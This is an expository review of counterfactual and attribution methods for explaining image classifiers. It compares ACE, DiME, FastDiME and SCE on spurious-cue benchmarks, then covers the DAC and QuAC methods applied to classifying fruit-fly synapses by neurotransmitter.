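$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{avg}\,|\Delta|}{\max |\Delta|} \qquad\qquad \text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

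The average leaves out the largest entry, so an edit that changes a single feature has a sparsity of 1. Diversity compares two counterfactuals for the same picture and is 0 if they change the features in the same proportions.

Gain is the only measure of whether the counterfactuals are useful. In a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation, a simulated user (a program with access to the correct answers) inspects the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data. The classifier trains again and is then tested on pictures that no longer contain the spurious correlation. Gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the earlier error, so going from 60 to 80 per cent correct is a gain of 50 per cent.

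### What the four methods achieved

Multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate gives the share of all attempts that flip both the classifier and its copy. Each cell in the table below shows the flip rate followed by this product, both in per cent.

| Task and network | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet18 | 99 / 97 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 75 |
| Blond hair, ResNet18 | 51 / 41 | 92 / 59 | 75 / 39 | 91 / 89 |
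| Smiling with tag, ResNet18 | 34 / 19 | 88.5 / 11 | 57.5 / 8.5 | 94 / 94 |
| Smiling with tag, transformer | 59 / 32 | 90 / 14 | 75 / 8 | 66.5 / 42.5 |
| Squares, ResNet18 | 3.4 / 3.4 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 24 / 8.8 | 100 / 96.1 |
| Tissue, ResNet18 | 56.5 / 16.5 | 93 / 41.5 | 77.5 / 46.5 | 53 / 53 |

All four methods work on plain smiles, where SCE is the weakest. SCE outperforms the others on the remaining tasks, by the most on squares and only barely on tissue. DiME flips 93 per cent of the tissue patches, but fewer than half of those flips also work on the copy. All of SCE's flips work on the copy, but it flips only 53 per cent of the patches.

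The results for photographs with a tag are surprising, because a localised cue should be easy to handle. DiME's robust flips fall from 91 per cent of attempts to 11 per cent when the tag is present. Its edits have a sparsity of only 4.3 per cent, so they change several things by similar amounts when adding or removing one tag might have been enough.

The next table gives the dominant rate and then the gain, for the tasks with a deliberate spurious cue.

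| Task and network | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling with tag, ResNet18 | 70.0 / 37.8 | 74.7 / 3.0 | 86.6 / 8.3 | 81.7 / 69.6 |
| Smiling with tag, transformer | 100 / 16.0 | 87.5 / −0.4 | 91.7 / 0.2 | 100 / 30.9 |
| Squares, ResNet18 | 36.7 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 9.3 | 7.4 / −3.3 | 103.9 / 93.4 |
| Tissue, ResNet18 | 12.8 / 7.0 | 2.1 / −3.8 | 64.5 / 16.3 | 64.8 / 22.0 |

On the grey squares, DiME's successful counterfactuals never changed the background most, although the network relies on it. Someone who studied them would misunderstand the classifier. On the tissue slides, ACE and DiME also mostly miss the dominant feature. Bender and colleagues write that SCE has the highest gain by a wide margin on every dataset, but this somewhat overstates its lead on tissue, where SCE reaches 22.0 and FastDiME 16.3.

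### Flat regions

A search that follows the gradient needs the classifier's score to change when the image changes slightly, and often it doesn't. The network has learned to separate backgrounds brighter than 0.5 from darker ones, but nothing in training requires its output to change between 0.8 and 0.6. If the output is flat there, slightly darkening a square picture with a background brightness of 0.8 doesn't change the score, and any remaining gradient is mostly noise. The search then stops or wanders, even though darkening the background further would change the decision.

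Part of the flatness comes from converting the network's scores into probabilities. When a class has a probability of 99.99 per cent, that probability changes 2,500 times more slowly with the underlying score than it does at the decision boundary. Most searches remove this effect by taking the logarithm of the target class's probability, but that doesn't help where the underlying score is also flat.

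Researchers met the problem earlier on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that is about the easiest dataset in the field. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tried to turn one digit into another. Wachter's search on pixels failed to produce the target digit. A search in the latent space of an autoencoder did better, but its 0 turned into something between a 0 and a 9, and its 3 did not become an 8. They suggest that the problem arises beyond the decision boundary. The gap between real 0s and real 9s is full of shapes that are neither, and the network's probability for "9" jumps from near 0 to near 1 somewhere inside that gap. Once the probability levels off near 1, the search can barely raise it further, so it stops at a shape that is still neither digit.

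Their remedy was to train several classifiers directly on latent vectors, where the transition is more gradual. The digits improved and accuracy fell only from 99 to 98 per cent. But this produces new classifiers that are easier to explain, which doesn't help someone who must explain an existing network that takes pixels. The difficulty has persisted. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports searches on a variant of MNIST that halt before reaching the target class because the gradient vanishes. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two older searches found nothing. REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space, failed on 10 per cent of MNIST digits and 21 per cent of blood-cell images. CEM failed on 17 per cent of the digits and 46 per cent of small pictures of clothing, but on none of the blood cells.

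### Dips in the score, and flips that mean nothing

Even where the classifier's score has a slope to follow, the search may end in one of the score's small accidental dips. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the dips that lie on the image manifold as local generalisation errors.

The depth of the dip determines how the search fails. If the score falls but stays positive, every direction from the bottom leads back up, so the search gets stuck without a flip, which lowers the flip rate. If the score falls below zero, the decision changes and the program reports success, but the picture is an adversarial example, which lowers the non-adversarial rate. ACE fails mainly in the first way on squares, and DiME fails in the second way on the tagged photographs. The diffusion model can't prevent either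 failure, because realistic pictures can also lie in a dip.

A penalty on distance makes the problem worse. When Chowdhury and colleagues added a penalty on pixel differences while training their own image generator, it began to flip the classifier's decision with invisible noise instead of visibly changing the picture. They test for this by blurring the counterfactual and classifying it again. On MNIST, the share that reached the target class fell after blurring from 100 per cent to 61 and 79 per cent for two competing methods, but only to 99 per cent for theirs. The test needs no second network, but blurring would also erase a real cue if the cue is fine detail, as in a retinal photograph.

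### A preference for small features

As with the beak and the wing bar, a distance penalty favours changing the cue that covers fewer pixels. If the square covers a twentieth of the picture, changing the background adds 19 times as much to the summed pixel difference as changing the square by the same amount. Bender and colleagues made the spurious cue the larger one in these pictures to expose such a bias, which would produce dominant rates like DiME's 0 and FastDiME's 7.4 per cent.

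Distance penalties alone do not explain the bias, though. SCE also uses one, along with RePaint, and changes the background about as often as it should. When Bender and colleagues removed both from SCE, its dominant rate on squares fell from 103.9 to 25.8 per cent, whereas removing the penalty should have helped if it alone caused the bias.

### How SCE searches

SCE's main idea is to follow the gradient of a smoother network. It first trains this network, called the surrogate, to imitate the classifier on a wider range of inputs than usual, including adversarially altered pictures and blends of two pictures with labels blended to match. Softened labels discourage extreme confidence, and the surrogate's activation functions curve where the usual ones have a sharp corner. The surrogate should keep the classifier's broad trends and lose the small dips.

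Then, for each counterfactual, SCE repeats four steps:

1. Take a step down the surrogate's gradient, computed through the diffusion model.
2. Undo any change that an earlier counterfactual for the same picture has already made. This is the "lock" that forces the second counterfactual to differ from the first.
3. Use RePaint to restore the original pixels outside the main edit. ACE does this once at the end, which can spoil a finished counterfactual, while SCE does it at every step.
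4. Ask the original classifier, and stop if its decision has changed by a large enough margin.

The surrogate therefore only guides the search, and the output of the network under study still determines when the search ends. SCE usually finds one or two counterfactuals per picture before the lock prevents any further changes.

Bender and colleagues removed the components one at a time, on squares only. All figures are percentages.

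| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Without the smooth surrogate | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Without the distance penalty and RePaint | 100 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| Without the lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

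Without the surrogate, SCE flips 2 per cent of pictures, close to ACE's 3.4. This makes sense because the rest of SCE is much like ACE: a diffusion filter, a distance penalty and RePaint. So the obstacle on squares is almost certainly the shape of the classifier's score. We can't tell from the experiment whether flat regions or dips are the bigger problem, since smoothing reduces both. The lock matters much less here, since removing it eliminates nearly all the diversity but lowers the gain by only 3.5 points.

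SCE also fails on 47 per cent of tissue patches, which none of this explains. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, point to the design of RePaint and the lock, which work on regions of the picture and need features that occupy different places. A square and its background are separate in this way, but stain colour and tumour cells occupy the same pixels, so no region contains one without the other. The paper also describes a conflict between sparse edits and flips when a network relies on two cues about equally, as in the bird network that accepts either a red beak or a white wing bar. A sparse edit changes one cue and leaves the other supporting the original class, so the decision changes only about half the time. This conflict may contribute to the failures on tissue, where tumour and hospital predict the label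 equally well.

### Do the results hold up?

The laboratory that built SCE also chose the datasets and defined the measures, most of which correspond to a component of SCE. The non-adversarial rate seems especially favourable to SCE. SCE's edits follow the gradient of a network that imitates the classifier and stop only when the classifier itself changes its prediction, so they already work on two networks before they are tested on a third.

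Overlapping teams have rerun the four methods twice, each time comparing them with a newer and much faster method of their own. Bender and Morik (2026) published their results in January, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues published theirs in October. They trained new classifiers, so these are not exact repeats. For squares, each cell below gives the share of attempts that flip both networks, then the gain.

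| | 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.1 / 9.3 | 6.0 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 69.1 |
| FastDiME | 8.8 / −3.3 | 6.5 / 8.8 | 6.9 / 66.3 |
| SCE | 96.1 / 93.4 | 36.0 / 88.8 | 92.1 / 90.6 |

The three older methods consistently fail on squares, never flipping both networks on more than about one attempt in eleven. Gain is much less stable. DiME's gain rose from 0 to 69.1 between January and October, although its flip rate hardly improved and both runs used training data in which background and square agreed 98 per cent of the time. ACE's gain in October varied across four training runs by as much as its average. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. Gain on squares is therefore a poor guide to how often a search succeeds, which somewhat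 weakens the 2025 comparison.

On the tissue slides, DiME had more robust flips than SCE in the October run (49.5 per cent against 43.0), but SCE had the higher gain (22.2 against −3.9). Each figure comes from a single training run, and no method in either year is reliable on these images.

The same paper raises a more basic objection to the measures, which is that all of them except gain depend on some network's output. If an edit contains a pattern that fools every network trained on the same data, it will pass the copy test, and it may score well on sparsity and diversity too. The team thinks this happened to SCE on faces. SCE changed the output of both the blond-hair classifier and its copy on 96.5 per cent of attempts, but in sixteen randomly chosen photographs it often did so by adding masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face.

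### Whose mistake is a strange edit?

Bender and colleagues judged such pictures more favourably in 2025. When SCE had to remove a smile, it sometimes covered the smile with heavy make-up and sometimes drew a black outline around the face without changing the mouth. They presented these as two ways of reducing the smile that SCE had revealed. They also argue that an ugly counterfactual which exposes the features a classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one which doesn't. That seems right, but the viewer still has to work out whether the ugliness comes from the classifier or from the image generator.

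In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ACE to find what would make a classifier change its prediction from "young" to "old". In some photographs of women, ACE put dark patches on the chin. They attribute the patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the CelebA dataset. They call the patches an artefact and the resulting explanations meaningless.

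But either the diffusion model or the classifier could have picked up the correlation. The diffusion model learned from these faces and may draw traces of a beard whenever it makes a face look older, regardless of what the classifier responds to. Or the classifier may have learned to treat a dark chin as evidence of age. The patch would then be a correct explanation, and removing it to improve the picture would hide the sort of spurious cue that people use counterfactuals to find.

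One of Qiao and colleagues' experiments favours the second reading. Their own method penalises changes to features that it identifies as spurious, and on the smile task, fewer decisions changed as they strengthened this penalty. They conclude that many of the flips under a weak penalty had relied on spurious shortcuts. If so, the classifier was using those shortcuts, and the penalty hides them. The experiment was about smiles, though, so it doesn't settle how the age classifier responds to a dark chin.

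A researcher could test whether the classifier responds to the patch by copying only the patch onto the original photograph and checking whether the score for "old" clearly rises. Running the diffusion model without the classifier's gradient would also help, because any patches that still appear must come from the generator. The two causes can occur together, as when the generator adds a beard because beards are common among older faces and the search keeps it because the beard raises the score.

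The same doubt applies to hair colour. Theobald and colleagues found that a latent-space search meant to change only the hair also changed people's apparent gender and added make-up. SCE also altered male and female features to flip the blond-hair classifier, which Bender and colleagues took as evidence of a Clever Hans strategy. Blond hair is correlated with being female in CelebA, so a classifier could easily learn the shortcut, but a generator could just as easily learn to produce the two together.

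### A simulated user, and a proposal

No person judged whether these edits were understandable. Bender and colleagues defend their simulated user by arguing that anyone can reproduce the result and that explanations don't score higher for matching what people expect. Both are real advantages, but a program with access to the correct answers can use a change in stain colour that a pathologist would overlook, so gain may overstate what a human would learn from the same pictures. Bender, Kunz and colleagues list a blinded study with human viewers as future work.

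Attribution methods avoid most of these difficulties because they have no search that could get stuck. Plain gradients are close to zero where the classifier's output is flat, but LRP can still return a map there.

Bender and colleagues end their paper by proposing to combine counterfactuals with attribution, but they did not test the proposal. LRP provides a simple local stand-in for the classifier for each prediction. A counterfactual search might follow that stand-in where the classifier's own gradient is flat or misleading, much as SCE follows its surrogate. They also propose using a counterfactual as the baseline for attribution. This requires a successful search, and on the tissue slides even SCE would provide no baseline for almost half of the patches.

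## Fly synapses: class differences that experts cannot see

Four years before Bender and colleagues made this proposal, a laboratory at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia tried using a counterfactual as the baseline on electron microscope images of fruit-fly brains. These images are a good test for subtle cues because a network can classify them with high accuracy, while the biologists who work with them cannot.

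### The classifier

A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to others by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Some neurotransmitters mostly excite the receiving neuron and others mostly inhibit it, so a wiring diagram of the brain is hard to interpret without knowing which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. In larger animals, experts can tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by the shape of the vesicles (the tiny sacs that hold the neurotransmitter) or by the symmetry of the synapse, but nobody can do this reliably in insects. Biologists instead use genetic tools and antibody stains, which can take weeks for each cell type. They know the neurotransmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain.

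Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a convolutional network on synapses from cells whose neurotransmitter was already known. The network takes a cube of image data 640 nanometres wide, centred on a synapse, and scores each of six neurotransmitters, including acetylcholine, GABA, glutamate and dopamine. On 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons it had not trained on, its average accuracy was 87 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. When the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses were combined by vote, average accuracy was 94 per cent.

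Accuracy this high on images that experts can't read could come from a spurious cue. Neurons with the same neurotransmitter may cluster in the same part of the brain, and the network might use the surroundings instead of the synapse. Eckstein and colleagues therefore trained on some brain regions and tested on others, then did the same with groups of neurons of different developmental origin. Accuracy stayed high in both tests. The network also correctly classified 96 per cent of about 29,000 acetylcholine neurons in the optic lobe, a region that barely appeared in the training data. It probably doesn't depend on location or developmental origin, but these results don't show which cues it uses.

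### Why heatmaps and generated images each fell short

The team first tried standard attribution methods. *What's in a QuAC?*, a later account from the same laboratory, Funke Lab, reports that the methods gave different answers for the same synapse and that some highlighted the whole synapse. According to the 2024 study, the cause was "distractors", features that vary between images regardless of class, such as the synapse's orientation, the thickness of the tissue slice and the overall brightness. Even a compact highlight on the cleft, the gap between the two neurons, would not have shown whether the cleft's brightness, width or length mattered.

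Distractors seem to account for much of the variation between fly synapses. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Synapse Types from EM Images*, Shetty and Huang (2025) trained a network, without neurotransmitter labels, to represent synapses from the same fragment of a neuron similarly and synapses from different fragments differently. All the synapses of a neuron normally release the same neurotransmitter, so they hoped the synapses would group by neurotransmitter. The synapses did form distinct groups, but in a two-dimensional plot the groups had little to do with neurotransmitters. Such a plot can hide a weaker separation, so the representations may still differ by neurotransmitter. But the most conspicuous differences evidently concern something else, and a useful explanation has to leave them out.

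A generated counterfactual avoids this problem in principle, because it shows the same synapse twice, with the same orientation and brightness. But the generator also changes features that don't matter to the classification. In one of Funke Lab's examples, it redrew a membrane unnecessarily. When a generator adds heavy make-up to a face, viewers can at least see that something is odd, but viewers who can't tell the synapse classes apart can't know which changes mattered.

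### A counterfactual as the baseline

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, combined counterfactuals with attribution. Their method, DAC, begins with a cycle-GAN, which trains two generators together. One turns images of class A into images of class B, and the other does the reverse. Each is trained against its own discriminator. The generators are also trained so that translating an image to the other class and back reproduces the original, which encourages them to keep the orientation and background. Their architecture also makes it easy to leave an image unchanged.

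This training doesn't use the classifier, so nothing has to follow its gradient through the flat regions and accidental dips that defeated the searches on grey squares. But the generated image then shows how the classes differ in the data, whether or not the classifier uses the difference. Explaining a particular classifier takes more work, but showing how the classes differ is enough for some purposes. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) edits images with a diffusion model and no classifier, and its edited pictures of simulated black holes brought out differences in the bright ring and the wisps around it that experts had not identified.

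In DAC, the classifier first serves as a filter. Eckstein and colleagues keep a generated image only if the classifier gives the target class a score of at least 0.8. Then comes the attribution. Integrated gradients normally fade the picture in from black, but here they fade the real image $x$ into its counterfactual $x'$ while following the score $F_B$ of the target class:

$$\text{D-IG}_i(x, x') = (x'_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_B\big(x + \alpha (x' - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

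The factor in front of the integral is zero for every pixel that the generator left unchanged, so any distractor it preserved is absent from the map. The integral is close to zero for a pixel that the generator changed but that has little effect on the classifier's output. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the generator brightens a membrane pixel by 0.3 and a pixel in the cleft by 0.06. The average gradient is 0.001 for the membrane pixel and 0.05 for the cleft pixel. Subtracting one image from the other would score the membrane pixel five times higher. The formula multiplies each change by its average gradient, so the membrane pixel scores 0.0003 and the cleft pixel scores 0.003, which is ten times higher.

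By the completeness property, the pixel scores add up to $F_B(x') - F_B(x)$. In the 2024 study the real image also had to score at least 0.8 for its own class, which leaves at most 0.2 for any other, so the total is at least 0.6. The map therefore always divides a large change in the classifier's output among the pixels. But it assigns no score to evidence that the two images share, even if the classifier relies on it, as with the wing bar when only the beak was removed.

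Eckstein and colleagues adapted four other methods in the same way. DeepLift, the most successful of the four on synapses, compares each network unit's activation on the image with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back to the pixels. "Input times gradient" is a related but cruder method that uses the gradient at a single point. For Grad-CAM, they subtracted one image's feature maps from the other's, and for Guided Grad-CAM, they sharpened the result with a second, pixel-level map.

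### Hybrid images and the DAC score

Having two versions of the same picture also makes it possible to check a heatmap by experiment. The pixels that score above some threshold form a mask $m$, equal to 1 inside the highlighted region and 0 outside it. Eckstein and colleagues copy the real pixels inside the mask into the counterfactual, which gives a hybrid image:

$$x_H = m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot x'$$

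If the mask contains what the classifier uses, the hybrid should return to class A. The measured effect is the rise in that class's score, $\Delta = F_A(x_H) - F_A(x')$. Small gaps in the mask are filled and its edge is blurred before copying, so that the classifier doesn't react to a seam.

Goyal and colleagues also swapped regions between images, but their two photographs showed different birds. Here both images show the same synapse, so the swapped patch fits its surroundings. This is also an advantage over deletion tests, where a network's confidence may fall only because it was not trained on images with holes.

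Lowering the threshold enlarges the mask until it covers the whole picture and the hybrid is the real image again. The DAC score is the area under the curve of $\Delta$ against the share of the picture that the mask covers, averaged over all images and class pairs. Suppose swapping everything raises the score of class A by 0.9. With a good map, swapping 5 per cent of the pixels might produce the whole rise, for an area of about 0.88. If the rise is proportional to the share of pixels swapped, the area is 0.45. To explain a single image, the team picks the mask that minimises mask size minus $\Delta$, which favours a small region with a large effect.

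The table gives the DAC scores for a VGG network, a plain convolutional design. Each cell shows the ordinary method's score, then the score for the version with a counterfactual. The last two columns use drawings of simple shapes.

| | MNIST | Synapses | Odd or even triangles | Missing shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
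| Input times gradient | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.88 |
| Difference image | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random masks | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual version beats the ordinary one in every comparison. On synapses, ordinary DeepLift is hardly better than random masks, and ordinary Grad-CAM is clearly worse than random. This is a reason for caution about similar uses of Grad-CAM. *Automatic classification and neurotransmitter prediction of synapses in electron microscopy* used Grad-CAM maps to work out which features of a synapse matter in *Ciona*, a sea squirt, though with different images and a different network.

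However, the test favours the new methods. It scores how well a heatmap picks out the pixels that distinguish the real image from one particular counterfactual, which the ordinary methods never receive. An ordinary heatmap could correctly mark evidence that both images contain and still score badly, so the gap between the two figures in a cell doesn't measure how wrong the ordinary heatmap is about the classifier.

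### When subtraction is enough

A fairer comparison is with the difference image, which uses the same two pictures but doesn't use the classifier to rank the pixels. On MNIST it ties with the best attribution method at 0.84. On synapses it reaches only 0.63, compared with 0.79 for DeepLift and 0.75 for integrated gradients. The pair of images therefore accounts for about 0.20 of DeepLift's total gain of 0.36 on synapses, and the attribution accounts for the remaining 0.16. The other three methods score between 0.62 and 0.65, about the same as the difference image.

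The digits are easy because they are bright strokes on an empty background. The generator changes a stroke and little else, so nearly every altered pixel matters. An electron microscope image is grey texture throughout, and the generator can change any of it. Attribution is worth adding when the generator changes things that the classifier ignores. A researcher can check whether this is happening by scoring the difference image first.

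A poor attribution method can make the results worse. When Eckstein and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with a ResNet, the difference image scored highest, at 0.83, while Grad-CAM with a counterfactual scored 0.44, slightly below random masks. The network's last convolutional stage shrinks the image to a single cell, so a Grad-CAM map taken from there could not locate anything, which probably explains the low score.

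They drew the shape datasets to include classes that have no obvious location. In the first, each picture contains between one and six triangles of random size, position and brightness, and the classes are "odd" and "even". No particular triangle makes the number odd, so it's unclear what an ordinary heatmap ought to highlight. A counterfactual only has to add or remove one triangle, and the map can then mark that triangle. (The ResNet never learned to do better than chance on this task, so only the VGG has scores for it.)

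In the second dataset, each picture shows two of three shapes, and the class is the missing one. A picture of a triangle and a square belongs to the class "no disc". An ordinary heatmap can't highlight the missing disc, and it often highlights both visible shapes. The generator can change the class to "no square" by replacing the square with a disc, which makes the location of the change obvious. With the counterfactual, the score for integrated gradients rises from 0.48, the same as for random masks, to 0.91. For the ResNet, it rises from 0.26 to 0.98. But the difference image also scores 0.91 and 0.98, so the improvement here comes from the counterfactual.

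All these figures come from one classifier of each design and one cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, so we don't know how much they would change if the networks were retrained. The differences of 0.12 and 0.16 on synapses are probably large enough to remain after retraining, but a difference of 0.02 may not be.

### What the score leaves out

The DAC score is averaged only over successful translations. If the cycle-GAN succeeded on only one synapse in ten, the score would exclude the other nine and could still be 0.79. Bender and colleagues' flip rate would reveal such a failure. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable when every image needs an explanation, and that the successfully translated images may be a biased sample.

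GANs also tend to learn only some of the varieties within a class, which is called mode collapse. If dopamine synapses come in three forms and the generator produces only one, features of the other two will never appear in a counterfactual. Funke Lab describes an extreme case from its own work in which every generated image looked the same, whatever the input. The classes must also resemble each other. Eckstein and colleagues don't expect a cycle-GAN to meaningfully turn a picture of a mouse into one of a tree.

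Every pair of classes also needs its own cycle-GAN, and each took about five days to train on one graphics card. Six neurotransmitters make 15 pairs, and ten digits make 45. In total, the experiments used roughly 320 card-days for the generators and 15 for all the attribution. A thousand ImageNet classes would need 499,500 cycle-GANs. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* also scores the changes in a counterfactual by attribution and does not need a generator for each pair, but its search again depends on the classifier's gradient.

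The most serious objection is that the same classifier filters the pairs, produces the map and scores the hybrids, so a patch of texture that happens to fool it would pass all three steps. The cycle-GAN is less likely to produce such a patch than a search that follows the classifier's gradient. But the team then looks for the smallest masks with the largest effects, and doing this across thousands of images is likely to pick out patches that fool the classifier by chance. Testing the hybrids on a second network, as Bender and colleagues later did with their counterfactuals, would have helped. The 2024 study did something better and went back to the real images.

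### Features measured on real synapses

For that study the team retrained the classifier on flat images because the cycle-GANs could not efficiently handle cubes. The explanations therefore apply to a similar network, not the published one. For each pair of neurotransmitters, the researchers inspected the 40 images with the smallest masks and wrote down what had changed. They counted a difference only if it appeared in both directions. For instance, turning GABA into acetylcholine made the cleft brighter, and the reverse made it darker. This rule excludes changes that the generator makes in the same way for every target.

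At least one difference turned up for every pair of classes, but some were tiny. The vesicles of GABA and glutamate synapses, for example, differ in diameter by less than a pixel, which would be almost impossible to notice without two versions of the same synapse side by side.

Eckstein and colleagues then outlined the structures by hand in 222 real images of acetylcholine, GABA and glutamate synapses, without knowing which neurotransmitter the network had predicted. The measurements confirmed the differences:

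- Acetylcholine synapses have a brighter cleft than the other two ($p \le 0.0001$).
- Glutamate synapses have larger vesicles than GABA synapses ($p \le 0.001$).
- Glutamate synapses have a darker T-bar, a T-shaped structure where the neuron releases its vesicles, than acetylcholine synapses ($p \le 0.001$).

The vesicle result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treats 2,535 vesicles as independent measurements. They come from at most 137 synapses, and vesicles in the same synapse may well resemble each other.

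This is still the best evidence in the project, because neither the generator nor the classifier was involved in the measurements. Arends and colleagues found that heatmaps vary between training runs. That would be a fair objection to a list of features taken straight from the masks, but it doesn't apply to a difference in brightness that people have measured on real synapses. The measurements can't prove that the classifier uses this difference, and the evidence for that is still the hybrid images.

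The three features also don't explain much of the network's accuracy. Eckstein and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to cleft brightness, T-bar brightness and vesicle size. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.52 in choosing between three neurotransmitters, where guessing would give 0.33. The test set contained only about 44 synapses, so the true figure is uncertain by roughly 0.15 in either direction, but it is still well below the network's. The team concludes that the list of features is incomplete.

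Crude measurements and a linear model probably explain part of the shortfall. The preference for small masks, which has much the same effect as a distance penalty, may explain another part. If the classifier also uses a distributed cue, such as a slight difference in texture across the whole image, flipping the decision would take a large mask, so the image would rank near the bottom and nobody would look at it.

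### QuAC

In December 2024 Adjavon and four colleagues, including Eckstein, released a successor, Quantitative Attributions with Counterfactuals (QuAC). It replaces the cycle-GANs with a StarGAN, a single generator that can translate between all the classes, so each pair of classes no longer needs its own model. If the first attempt to convert a synapse fails, the researcher can generate more images and keep one that the classifier assigns to the target class. Funke Lab writes that this converted a majority of the acetylcholine and dopamine synapses. Some synapses still drop out, so the sample may still be biased.

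The 2021 method copied real pixels into the generated image, which kept the generator's unnecessary changes everywhere else. QuAC instead copies generated pixels into the real image. To choose which pixels to copy, it tries 100 thresholds for each attribution method and looks for the smallest mask with the largest effect. The finished counterfactual is the original image with a small part redrawn, without the unnecessary changes to the membrane.

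This changes what the experiment tests. If a real patch restores class A in a generated picture, the patch is sufficient in those surroundings, whereas if a generated patch flips an otherwise real picture, the content it replaced was necessary for the classification. Biologists usually want to know what was necessary, and in that test the picture they look at is mostly real. The formula for integrated gradients changes too, since the path now runs from the generated image to the real one and follows the score of the real class. With only two classes, the map is exactly the same, because one score rises by as much as the other falls.

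Researchers look at the highest-scoring explanations first. In acetylcholine and dopamine synapses, Funke Lab noticed changes in the length of the cleft, the size of some vesicles and the post-synaptic densities, which are dark patches on the receiving side. The lab says that about ten images were enough to get a good idea of which changes would alter the classifier's prediction.

Funke Lab's *QuAC* describes a second test, on synthetic images of cells with different levels of protein aggregation. The researchers built the class difference into these images, so they knew the right answer. The laboratory reports that QuAC recovers known features in benchmarks of this sort, which is a useful check that the procedure can work. But protein clumps are presumably compact objects, so success with them is weaker evidence that QuAC can find a faint change in brightness or texture.

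The method also depends on a classifier that already performs well. Funke Lab's guide for new users, *So you’ve decided to use QuAC…*, suggests the method for cases where variation between cells hides the difference between two conditions, but a trained classifier has shown that the difference exists. It advises users to check that the generated images look as they expect before going on, which is hard to do when nobody knows what the difference should look like.

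### Kenyon cells

The classifier makes one large error, on Kenyon cells, which are neurons that help the fly process smells. They release acetylcholine, but the classifier predicts dopamine for 99.9 per cent of them in both of the fly brains that Eckstein and colleagues examined. People who use the predictions work around this error. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, for example, replaces the prediction with acetylcholine for about 1,600 Kenyon cells.

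Eckstein and colleagues had left Kenyon cells out of the training data because their synapses look unusual and probably release other substances as well. They considered several explanations for the error, and contamination of the test images by nearby dopamine synapses can't be the main cause. Kenyon cells sit among many dopamine neurons, so a cube centred on a Kenyon synapse might include part of a dopamine synapse. But this should happen much more often on the cells' axons, where dopamine neurons are dense, than on their dendrites, where they are sparse. The network predicts dopamine for 77 per cent of the axons and 95 per cent of the dendrites.

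The same contamination could have impaired training. Cubes labelled "dopamine" may often have included parts of nearby Kenyon cells, and the network may have learned to use those parts as a spurious cue for dopamine. Alternatively, Kenyon synapses may look like dopamine synapses, perhaps because of the other substances they release.

Funke Lab used QuAC to find what would have to change for the classifier to give the correct answer. The lab examined 100 high-scoring explanations that changed a Kenyon cell synapse's label from "dopamine" to "acetylcholine" and noted each change. Three of the common changes matched differences the lab had already found between acetylcholine and dopamine synapses that the classifier labeled correctly. The lab concludes that Kenyon cells look dopaminergic, or at least more like the dopamine synapses in the training data than the acetylcholine ones.

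This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The StarGAN learned a set of changes that turn dopamine synapses into acetylcholine synapses, and it may apply them to any input. If shortening the cleft always raises the acetylcholine score, it will do so even for a Kenyon cell synapse whose cleft was never unusually long. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations makes this more likely. The result is still some evidence against the spurious cue, because the changes were in the synapse and not in its neighbours.

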